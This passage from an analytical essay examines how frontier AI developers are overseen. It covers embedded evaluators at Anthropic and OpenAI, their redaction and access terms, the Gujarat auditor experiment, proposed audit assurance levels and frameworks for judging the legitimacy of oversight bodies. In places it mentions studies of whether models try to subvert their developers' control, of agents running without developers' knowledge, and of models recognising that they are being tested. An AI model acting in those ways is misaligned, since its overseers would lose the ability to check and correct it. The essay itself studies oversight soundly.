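| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Ongoing; METR took no payment for the assessment it published in November, but used Anthropic's models for free |
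| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control in training, tests or internal use | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a second assessment, of its monitoring, is planned | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay | The first phase covers one training run |
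| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Six weeks; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and workspace |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Examining a model's internals to monitor and debug training | As for METR, though Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Continuing collaboration |

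Most of these pilots end within weeks or months, so OpenAI could drop a critical evaluator by declining to arrange another pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the two organisations intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator in that position has some reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI during the pilot.

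Delaying disclosure can be justified, because time to fix a security hole protects users. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits it to warning a developer in advance about security flaws that attackers could exploit and that the developer could fix. The policy treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked for time to fix findings in general when it published its principles for assessors. But if a released model deceives people, a delay leaves its users uninformed and mostly benefits the company.

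OpenAI's programme disappointed many safety researchers because Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

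Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes this rule and a provision that partly remedies it by letting Apollo Research disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also keep out an employee's true account of a problem that nobody had written down. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in good evaluators, but thinks the company has retreated from Altman's pledge.

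### What readers cannot check

METR's first large publication on Anthropic under these closer relations shows how much a redaction clause can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data. That is roughly 140 person-days, about a third of what the AI Office's safety unit could spend on a single release by the earlier calculation. The METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and concluded that the speedup was considerable.

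METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its overall view of the risks, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could state the view itself freely. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers far more than the narrow categories it announced in October. METR had started the work in August, so older terms may have applied. Its next assessment will be a better test of whether Anthropic limits redactions to those categories.

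Anthropic's reason was that the removed information could help other developers move faster. This reason serves its commercial interest, but it is also a safety argument, since faster rivals would put more pressure on everyone. The same reason would justify hiding nearly any evidence about how AI speeds up research, however important it was to the public.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the missing evidence. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused a week later, saying that Anthropic could not share the unredacted report and adding, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). As a result, the elected politicians on the committee know less about Anthropic than six people from METR, a private American non-profit.

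One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is that Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members can halt a release. The public still won't see the complete findings.

### Dependence without payment

None of this depends on anyone having bribed an evaluator. The clearest evidence of how access alone affects what evaluators write comes from METR. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the process:

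- Any company could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone.
- METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.
- In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is often good editing. But an evaluator with a legal right of access would not have needed to offer companies the option to withdraw without public notice. Because of that option, readers cannot know from the list of participants whether another company joined and then left when it disliked the results.

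METR's ties to the industry go beyond individual assessments. METR says on its home page that companies have also given it free access to their models for its research and engineering. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants with such ties to a company would probably have to let someone else audit it.

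Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Turning down a sale of that size is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve a training run, which is closer to consulting than to oversight.

Evaluators sometimes contradict the developers they depend on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement even though it probably annoyed people at Anthropic. This case doesn't show what METR would do if it thought the risk was high and a release worth billions depended on its answer.

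### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives make auditors more honest comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid an auditor accredited by the state's pollution regulator. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent the results to the regulator.

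Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with that regulator to test a different system over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The control group kept the old system. For the other plants, they made several changes at once:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
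2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover honest measurement.
3. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy, as judged by the back-checks.

The researchers also had engineers take independent measurements at plants in the control group, which were still audited under the old system. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings lay just below the legal limit, which honest errors would not explain.

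Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with a limit. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups during the same period, and they too reported more truthfully when someone other than the plant chose and paid them and might check their work. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

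Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. After the experiment, the researchers had independent teams measure emissions, which were lower in these plants by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much emissions vary between plants). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

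The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each achieved. Central payment might do little without back-checks, or the reverse.

### What carries over to a market with five clients

Central payment would be the easiest part of Gujarat's audit system to copy. Frontier developers could pay into a common fund that hired the evaluators, so no developer could threaten to take its money elsewhere. But several current evaluators already accept no payment. They need access, and a fund can't get them access if a developer refuses, whereas Gujarat's plants were legally required to undergo an audit.

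Random assignment works less well with few participants. An auditor in Gujarat could measure emissions at one factory and then at the next, but Goodfire's specialists in model internals cannot take over from SecureBio's biologists. An evaluator also needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, and much of that knowledge is no use at the next developer. With only about five developers, every evaluator will soon be assigned to the same one again. A public body could still choose at random among several qualified teams, which would at least prevent a developer from picking the friendliest.

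Back-checks are more promising, but a small market would need to repeat a larger share of the work. Suppose an evaluator falsifies every report and that checkers examine a fifth of them. The chance of catching at least one false report out of *k* is

1 − 0.8^*k*.

If each item has an independent 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who files 30 readings has a 99.9 percent chance of having at least one checked. For an evaluator who writes five reports a year, the chance is 67 percent. It would rise to about 97 percent if each report had an independent 50 percent chance of selection.

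The formula assumes that a second team would recognise a false report. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare both readings with the legal limit. A second AI evaluator could rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, or recalculate how much computing power the developer used. But there is no comparable measurement for checking a judgement that a model's risk is low, so two honest teams could reach different answers. If the model detects that it is being tested both times, both teams could also be wrong in the same way.

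Companies do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, so Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to concentrate on auditing. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that other scientists can argue over it and develop standards. In Gujarat, pollution limits already existed, and the reform only had to get auditors to report their readings honestly. For frontier AI, more honest reporting would help with claims that people already know how to check, but would help less with the most worrying ones.

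The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator who could punish plants. The reform raised *p*, the chance of noticing a violation, when *q* and *L* were already above zero for the worst offenders. An honest report on a frontier model has no such deterrent effect if the only person who can act on it is the chief executive who wants to release the model.

### Graded audits, pooled funds and licences

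Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a way to tell readers how much an audit is worth. Their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, describe how far an auditor relied on the company's word:

| Level | What it provides | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance, mostly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice; recommended as the starting point for all frontier AI |
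| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A label like this would stop a developer from presenting six weeks of limited access as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance because the model has changed. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving to or from the industry. They also want standard terms for audits, so that a company could not seek out a lenient auditor. Evaluators have begun to standardise terms themselves. Transluce will document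 its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If all the good evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer that refused them could not get a good evaluation.

The levels describe the auditor's confidence, not the public's. An auditor might have everything AAL-2 requires and still be unable to show readers the decisive evidence, as happened to METR. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports, but would send the full version to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would benefit from a larger market for audits but are also among the few people who have done this work.

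The paper calls for more work on alternatives to payment by the audited company but does not choose one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund and giving them stop authority. If a law made five developers each contribute $20 million a year, the fund would receive $100 million a year, ten times CAISSI's budget. A voluntary fund would be weaker, because five companies that disliked an evaluator could all stop contributing.

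Giving evaluators the authority to stop a release would correct the main weakness of the current arrangements, which is that a release can go ahead even after an evaluator finds a serious problem. It would also create a much stronger incentive to pressure evaluators. A mistaken stop could cost a developer billions, and a private group would be making a decision that many people would rather leave to a government or a court. A milder version would let evaluators impose a short pause, which a public official would then have to extend or lift.

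Other proposals would have the government license private verifiers. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggest that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The original version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given developers some protection against lawsuits if an approved private body had certified them.

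Private verifiers could pay better than the civil service and might adapt their methods faster than a legislature could. But if developers choose and pay them, they have the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat, who filed false reports despite their official accreditation. The government would have to check their work often enough that a lenient verifier expected to lose its licence. That threat would be less credible if only two firms could verify frontier models, because the government would hesitate to close one of them.

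### The federal bills

Congress is considering a bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential alternative that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill under consideration. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

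The dispute concerns licences and the power to block a model. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. This would let new organisations enter a field that has very few, and would keep the administration from excluding an evaluator it disliked. It would also let a developer hire an undemanding evaluator, unless another rule prevented it. Under a licensing system, a regulator could exclude evaluators that had proved careless or depended too heavily on one client.

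The draft would let the government block a model only if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This sounds much narrower than Anthropic's June proposal, under which failing a government test was enough. Anthropic has good reason to want a court involved after its dispute with the Pentagon. But evaluators rarely produce the kind of evidence this standard would require. METR's view that a model had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold while the risk was still low would fall far short of it. By the time anyone could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it.

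A law could let a regulator impose a brief delay on the basis of a licensed evaluator's written warning, then have a court decide whether a longer block was justified. That would preserve judicial review without requiring proof of an imminent disaster before anyone could look more closely.

Anthropic said that a passage in its text overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. White's letter to Parliament also mentioned another essay by Amodei, published that week, which set out five principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

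### Deep access and freedom to speak

At present, evaluators tend to give up some of their freedom to speak in exchange for deeper access. METR's six people at Anthropic can see a great deal but need permission to repeat parts of it. An independent researcher with an ordinary subscription can publish anything about a model but cannot see how the company trained it.

The trade can still be worth making. Suppose a developer has 100 serious safety problems. An outsider finds 20 and publishes them all. An embedded evaluator finds 60 and tells the company about all of them, but is allowed to publish only half, so the public learns about 30. With these numbers, the public learns more from the embedded evaluator as long as they are allowed to publish more than a third of their findings. If both evaluators worked, the public would learn at least as much as from either alone.

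Anthropic could have kept METR out, and then nobody outside the company would have examined its internal data on how fast AI was speeding up research. That is the best reply to Gyges, who thinks embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. METR's public conclusions have already led a parliamentary committee to ask questions. A government supervisor with the same access and more authority would be better, but none has been available.

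The reply fails if embedded evaluators replace something better. Legislators might decide they no longer need a supervisor because METR is already there, or a board might treat an evaluator's silence as approval. But an evaluator bound by contract may be silent either because it found nothing or because it isn't allowed to say what it found. The right to disclose that redactions affected a conclusion is therefore valuable, because it helps readers tell these cases apart without revealing the developer's trade secrets. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this kind of openness as an essential part of the arrangement.

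Developers could ease the trade-off without publishing their secrets by letting an evaluator send its full findings to a public authority bound to confidentiality. The AI Office might be able to use its existing powers to obtain some of what Anthropic withheld from the British committee. An evaluator with a guaranteed right to report to such an authority could still lose its access to the company for being too critical, but the company could no longer keep its findings from the authority.

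## Tests of legitimacy for an oversight body

A public authority that could read everything Anthropic withheld would hold power over the company, and people would be entitled to ask where that power came from. Bagg and Knight's *Legitimacy* (2014) treats this as a general political question about what entitles one person or group to give orders to another. Philosophers first asked it about kings and parliaments, but it applies equally to a regulator, a board or a team of evaluators.

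### What legitimacy is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy". For the sociologist Max Weber, an authority was legitimate if people believed in it, whether out of habit, devotion to a leader or trust in the law. Most philosophers call an authority legitimate only if its power is justified. A test for oversight bodies needs the philosophers' meaning, because under Weber's a regulator could become legitimate just by persuading people to believe in it.

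Legitimacy is easy to confuse with three other qualities. A body is legal if the law permits what it does, effective if it achieves its purpose, and trusted if people have confidence in it. It can have any of these without the others:

| Body | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Apartheid-era South African courts enforcing the pass laws | Legality | Legitimacy, since the people those laws confined had no vote |
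| Accredited pollution auditors in Gujarat under the old system | Legality | Effectiveness |
| The railway commission that Richard Olney predicted in 1892 | Public trust | Effectiveness |
| A billionaire's committee that could shut down every data centre | Effectiveness | Legitimacy |
| A regulator that an elected parliament creates but barely funds | Legality and a good claim to legitimacy | Effectiveness |

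A legitimate body can be wrong. The philosopher John Rawls thought that legitimacy demanded less than justice, so a legitimate institution could still make unjust decisions. By the same reasoning, a legitimate regulator might approve a model that later causes a disaster. The disaster would be a reason to improve the regulator, but it would not show that the regulator had no right to decide.

### Where legitimacy might come from

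John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that nobody could be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent", though he accepted tacit consent. David Hume objected that most states were founded by violence, without the people's consent. In AI, consent often comes from the wrong people. Developers sign agreements to be tested by UK AISI or METR, but the people an accident would harm are not parties to those agreements.

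Democracies mostly rely on authorisation instead of individual consent. Citizens elect a legislature, which can create a regulator, change its powers or abolish it. The AI Office has this kind of authorisation through the AI Act. UK AISI has no founding statute and gets weaker authorisation through the minister it answers to.

Citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality, yet use the law to coerce one another. Rawls held that they may do so only under a constitution whose essential parts all reasonable citizens could endorse. He also thought that on the most fundamental questions, officials should give reasons that people with different beliefs could share, a practice philosophers call public reason.

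Rawls's idea of public reason is useful for judging product approvals, though he did not have them in mind. If a regulator blocks a model because it helps amateurs make a pathogen, even the developer can examine the reason and argue with it, which it can't do if the real reason is that a minister dislikes the company. Public reason is less helpful when people agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk a medical breakthrough is worth.

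Accountability is easier to check. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Another body can impose those consequences. An ombudsman, for example, often exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it.

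Bovens excludes transparency and public consultation from accountability, though people often use the word for both. Transparency doesn't qualify because an official can publish a report that nobody in particular has to examine. Consultation doesn't qualify because it happens before a decision, while accountability concerns what someone has already done. Anthropic's exchange with Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee also falls short of Bovens's definition, because the company had no duty to supply METR's missing evidence and faced no formal consequence for refusing.

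Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, summarises Philip Pettit's condition for preventing domination: nobody should have an uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. Someone can dominate others without ever harming them. A developer that has always been careful, but could release anything tomorrow, still dominates the people who would bear the risk. A regulator that could hold up a company's model without giving a reason would dominate the company. In both cases, the remedy is to give those affected a practical way to contest the decision.

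*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) distinguishes legitimacy based on participation, where decisions express what the people want, from legitimacy based on results, where decisions solve problems that people cannot solve on their own and serve the common interest. Neither is enough alone. A government that waits for everyone to agree may solve nothing, and one that decides by majority may mistreat a minority. A government that relies on its results needs courts, elections and other checks to stop officials from serving themselves.

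Scharpf also describes how a country's decisions can affect people abroad who have no vote there, a problem that more democracy at home does not solve. In the 1990s the German central bank had a democratic mandate in Germany, but its interest rates could affect unemployment in France, where it had no such mandate. Frontier AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. An American regulator's decision about a model affects people in Kenya, who cannot vote for Congress. Even a perfectly democratic American regulator would have a weak claim to decide on their behalf.

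### Rost's six questions

Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, drew on several of these theories to write a test in which a rater answers six questions about an AI governance arrangement. One of the questions is called "legitimacy", but it covers only part of the meaning given above.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people bound by decisions get public reasons that they could reasonably accept? |
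| Accountability | Do information, debate and judgement all work, with an independent forum that has shown it will act? |
| Corrigibility | Can someone outside correct, limit or halt the AI system? |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest decisions effectively? |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works, with room for self-government where that makes sense? |
| Institutional resilience | Are there backups, so that one failure does not bring everything down? |

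Each answer gets one of four ratings. An arrangement is "strong" if working institutions meet the requirement and "adequate" if only minor gaps remain. It is "strained" if it partly meets the requirement but could not fix its deficiencies without reform, and "failing" if it does not meet the core of the requirement and has no working mechanism for doing so.

Rost applied the questions to six arrangements, listed roughly by how far the AI's abilities exceed its overseers'. They include American courts that use software to predict reoffending, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that contain AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is included because people often propose it as a model for AI oversight.

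| Dimension | Sentencing software | FDA and medical AI | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AISI | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
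| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The FDA does best because it can order recalls and has a sensible way to handle devices that change after approval. The agency and the manufacturer agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make without a new review. AI developers set similar thresholds in their safety frameworks, but they enforce those thresholds themselves.

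UK AISI fails the corrigibility test because it cannot require changes to a model or block its release. Its legitimacy is strained because a minister set it up without legislation and its mandate changed twice in 15 months. It does better on accountability, since it publishes findings and answers questions from members of Parliament. But if a developer refuses to let it test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

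The voluntary commitments fail on four of the six questions. No public body authorised them, no outside forum can demand an explanation, the people affected cannot contest a decision, and there is no backup if a company's own controls break down. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, critics thought it had weakened several commitments, but nobody outside the company could make it justify the change.

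### How far to trust the ratings

Rost acknowledges that one person assigned all the ratings and that six cases are too few to establish causes. The voluntary commitments also combine the most capable AI with the weakest institutions, so it is unclear which of the two caused their poor results. The FDA's good results suggest that institutions matter a lot, but the FDA mostly regulates much narrower systems.

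The paper's main pattern is that legitimacy and non-domination are strained or failing more often than corrigibility and resilience. Rost suggests that this is because people cannot assess or contest a decision they do not understand, whereas an official can switch off a system without understanding it. In the paper's table, non-domination is strained or failing in five arrangements, legitimacy in four, and corrigibility and resilience in three each. The pattern therefore depends on one or two ratings, which a second rater might well change.

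Two of the corrigibility ratings look inconsistent. UK AISI is rated as failing, while the voluntary commitments are rated as only strained because developers can correct their own models. But developers can also correct the models that UK AISI tests. The question is about correction from outside, so the commitments should probably fail too, which would make five failures out of six. Rost acknowledges that a reviewer could reasonably say so.

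Raters using the test can also mix up two relationships. Rost's accountability rating for UK AISI is partly about how the institute answers to Parliament, while the corrigibility rating is about its power over AI developers. A body could be very open with Parliament and have no influence on companies, or the reverse. Raters should specify which relationship each answer is about.

Some of the ratings are also out of date. They describe early 2026, before the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models and before Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators.

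### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that organisations will answer questions about control with statements that sound good but commit them to nothing. They propose three questions for anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

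An answer to any of these must contain four things:

1. the name of a person who owns the decision and can be questioned about it later, because a committee or a job title is not enough;
2. the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
3. a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge or how long a check took;
4. a stop that somebody has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or else an honest admission that neither has happened.

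If a reply lacked any of these, Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish it as a non-answer. The test's advantage is that two people will nearly always agree on whether a reply contains a date. They will agree much less often on whether a regulator has "significant gaps in public reasoning", a sign of strain in Rost's test.

However, the four requirements show only whether someone is in control, not whether they should be. A dictator's chief censor could meet all four by supplying a name, a date of appointment, the number of newspapers closed last year and evidence that the power to close them works, yet have no right to the job.

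The fourth requirement also has a loophole. A regulator that has never used its power to stop a release and an evaluator that has no such power can both truthfully write, "We have never stopped anything." Organisations should therefore also have to say whether they can stop a release and, if so, which law or contract gives them that power.

### Criteria for national AI regulation

A third test applies to whole countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) sets out 25 criteria in five categories, which range from safety and individual rights to economic growth. Each criterion has one or more parts, which evaluators score from 1 to 5, and they must cite the provision behind every score. If they cannot find out whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1, a precaution that Rost's test lacks.

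Prabhakar and colleagues score countries' AI policies partly on the independence and authority of the oversight body. A country gets a 1 if its policies specify neither, and a 5 if a statute strongly protects the body's independence and lets it make rules, investigate and enforce. They also score legal force. They would give 5 to the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, both binding laws, and 2 to Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework. They add that these scores do not show which approach works better.

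The overall score is of little use for judging an overseer. By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total. Independence and authority is one of four parts of a criterion, which is one of six in its category, so its share of the total is

1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120.

Moving from the worst possible score on this part to the best would raise a country's overall score by only 4/120, or about 0.03 points on the five-point scale. Readers interested in oversight therefore need the individual score rather than the total.

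The framework of Prabhakar and colleagues assesses what policies provide on paper, so a regulator with excellent powers that it never dared to use could do very well. Its answer to the fourth requirement of Rosenbacke and colleagues would reveal this, however. The framework is better suited to showing legislators which powers or protections their laws lack.

### The AI Office and METR's team at Anthropic

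The table compares the two main tests by applying the published indicators to the AI Office's oversight of frontier developers and to the six-person METR team at Anthropic, as both stood in early December 2026. Rost rated neither case, and another rater could easily move several of the results by one level.

| Question | AI Office | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Adequate: the European Parliament and national governments passed the Act, though appointed experts drafted the Code of Practice | Failing: Anthropic chose METR, and no public body authorised the arrangement |
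| Accountability | Adequate: Parliament can question the Commission, and courts can overturn its decisions | Failing: METR publishes reports, but no independent forum can make it or Anthropic explain what is missing |
| Corrigibility | Strained: the Commission can withdraw a model, but so far the office has relied on requests and dialogue | Failing: METR cannot stop anything |
| Non-domination | Strained: developers can go to court, but people whom a model might harm have no comparable way to force a decision | Failing: the public has no way to contest a release |
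| Subsidiarity | Adequate: models circulate throughout the EU, so a European body makes sense | Strained: a private contract covers models that affect people everywhere |
| Resilience | Strained: the safety unit is small and recruits people on one-year contracts | Strained: Anthropic has other evaluators too, but could end the access of all of them |

Rost rated the AI Act as a whole "adequate" for corrigibility. But the indicator for that rating includes demonstrated use of the power to correct, and the Commission has not announced any order to withdraw a frontier model. A new regulator can hardly avoid a "strained" rating on this question, however good its powers are.

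METR's failing rating on legitimacy applies to the whole arrangement, in which Anthropic decides what to release while an evaluator it chose observes. METR itself doesn't give anyone orders. If legitimacy is about justifying coercive power, as Rawls thought, METR needs a mandate no more than a newspaper does. It would need a much stronger mandate if it gained the authority to stop a release.

Now suppose both bodies had to answer Rosenbacke and colleagues' second question, about who checks from outside and what those outsiders can do.

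| Requirement | AI Office | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | Hard to supply: the Commission takes its formal decisions collectively | Easy to supply: METR can name whoever signs off its findings |
| A date | 2 August 2026, when the enforcement powers began | 15 October 2026, when Anthropic announced the team's access |
| A number | It could count the developers that changed something after a request, but it has only just begun | METR's previous assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks |
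| A stop used or tested, or an admission | It would have to admit that it has not yet used its power | It would have to admit that it has no such power |

METR could give a complete and honest answer in one paragraph. The AI Office would struggle to give the name and, for now, the number, so it could end up publishing a response that doesn't answer the question. METR therefore does better here, even though it has four failing ratings out of six on Rost's questions and the AI Office has none.

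The tests disagree because Rost is mostly concerned with where power comes from and who can challenge it, while Rosenbacke and colleagues want evidence that an identifiable person actually exercises it. Rost's result is the better guide to which body should be able to stop a release. METR is admirably candid about its lack of power, but that does not entitle it to more power.

The four requirements are more useful for finding out whether the AI Office can use its legal powers in practice. They also suggest two next steps. The Commission could name one commissioner to answer for each decision to restrict a model, and it could rehearse a withdrawal with a willing developer while outsiders timed it. METR has no equivalent remedy because it lacks a public mandate, which a rehearsal cannot provide.

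### Do experts need a democratic mandate?

It seems odd to let voters, or politicians who have never trained a model, decide who may judge whether AI is dangerous, just as it would be odd to vote on whether a bridge will hold. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's more careful version of this thought, an authority is normally justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. On that view, a good enough team of testers might have authority over a developer without anyone having elected it.

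Peter, a political philosopher, also argues that the legitimacy of a decision depends on more than respect for the citizens' will. An elected government may, for example, fail to protect people from climate change. This argument adds a condition to democratic support rather than replacing it.

Raz's condition is also hard to meet. Frontier AI testers have only a few years of results, while bridge engineers have a long record of bridges that stayed up. Rost cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who advises laypeople choosing between experts to consider, among other things, the experts' past accuracy, whether other experts agree with them and whether they have conflicts of interest. AI testers do not yet do well on any of these, because their record is short, researchers disagree enormously about the size of the danger, and many testers depend on developers for access.

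Even if the risk were known perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether to accept it, and that decision is not technical. Suppose all experts agreed that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and would probably speed up cancer research by several years. A healthy 25-year-old and a cancer patient might reasonably want different decisions, and expertise in AI does not settle whose view should count for more.

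A legislature can give an oversight body its mandate by deciding what the body is for and roughly how much risk is acceptable. Experts can then judge whether a particular model meets the standard, so voters do not have to approve each test result. Central banks work in a similar way. The law sets their purpose, and economists decide on interest rates.

### Would legitimacy slow down urgent action?

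If AI agents were breaking into hospitals tonight, a regulator that first held a public consultation would act too late. This is a serious worry for any theory of legitimacy that requires wide agreement. Scharpf makes the same point about consensual democracy, where seeking agreement can block every effective solution.

However, most of what the tests cover can be settled before an emergency, when a legislature can decide who may shut down a system, on what evidence and for how long. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after a decision, so an official could stop the agents immediately and explain why to a committee the following week. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal.

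The objection is stronger when no suitable body exists yet. If Britain had waited for a statute before creating UK AISI, developers would have spent longer judging their own models. UK AISI is imperfect, but it does better on Rost's questions about legitimacy than that arrangement does.

A government in a hurry could therefore set up a provisional overseer that closes after two years unless the legislature votes to keep it. Expiry dates are weaker protection than they look, though. Congress attached one to many of the surveillance powers it granted after the attacks of September 2001, then made most of those powers permanent in 2006. The renewal vote would be a stronger safeguard if an outside review of the overseer's work had to come first.

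### Are the tests themselves biased?

Both main tests come from people with an interest in the results. Rost runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, and such organisations matter more if current governance looks inadequate. Rost also devised the six questions and gave all the ratings. Three of the four people who wrote the rival test work on tools for reviewing decisions, and companies might buy more of these tools if they had to keep the records the paper recommends.

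Both papers disclose these interests, and people who write tests for oversight usually have a stake in it. The interests don't make either test wrong, but they are a good reason to have someone else apply the tests before relying on the results.

Prabhakar and colleagues describe how to do this. Two evaluators score the same material separately, and someone calculates how well they agree before they discuss their differences. The calculation has to allow for luck. Rost gave 4 strong, 13 adequate, 14 strained and 5 failing ratings. If a second rater handed out the same mix of ratings at random, the expected share of matches would be

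(4² + 13² + 14² + 5²) / 36² = 31.3 percent.

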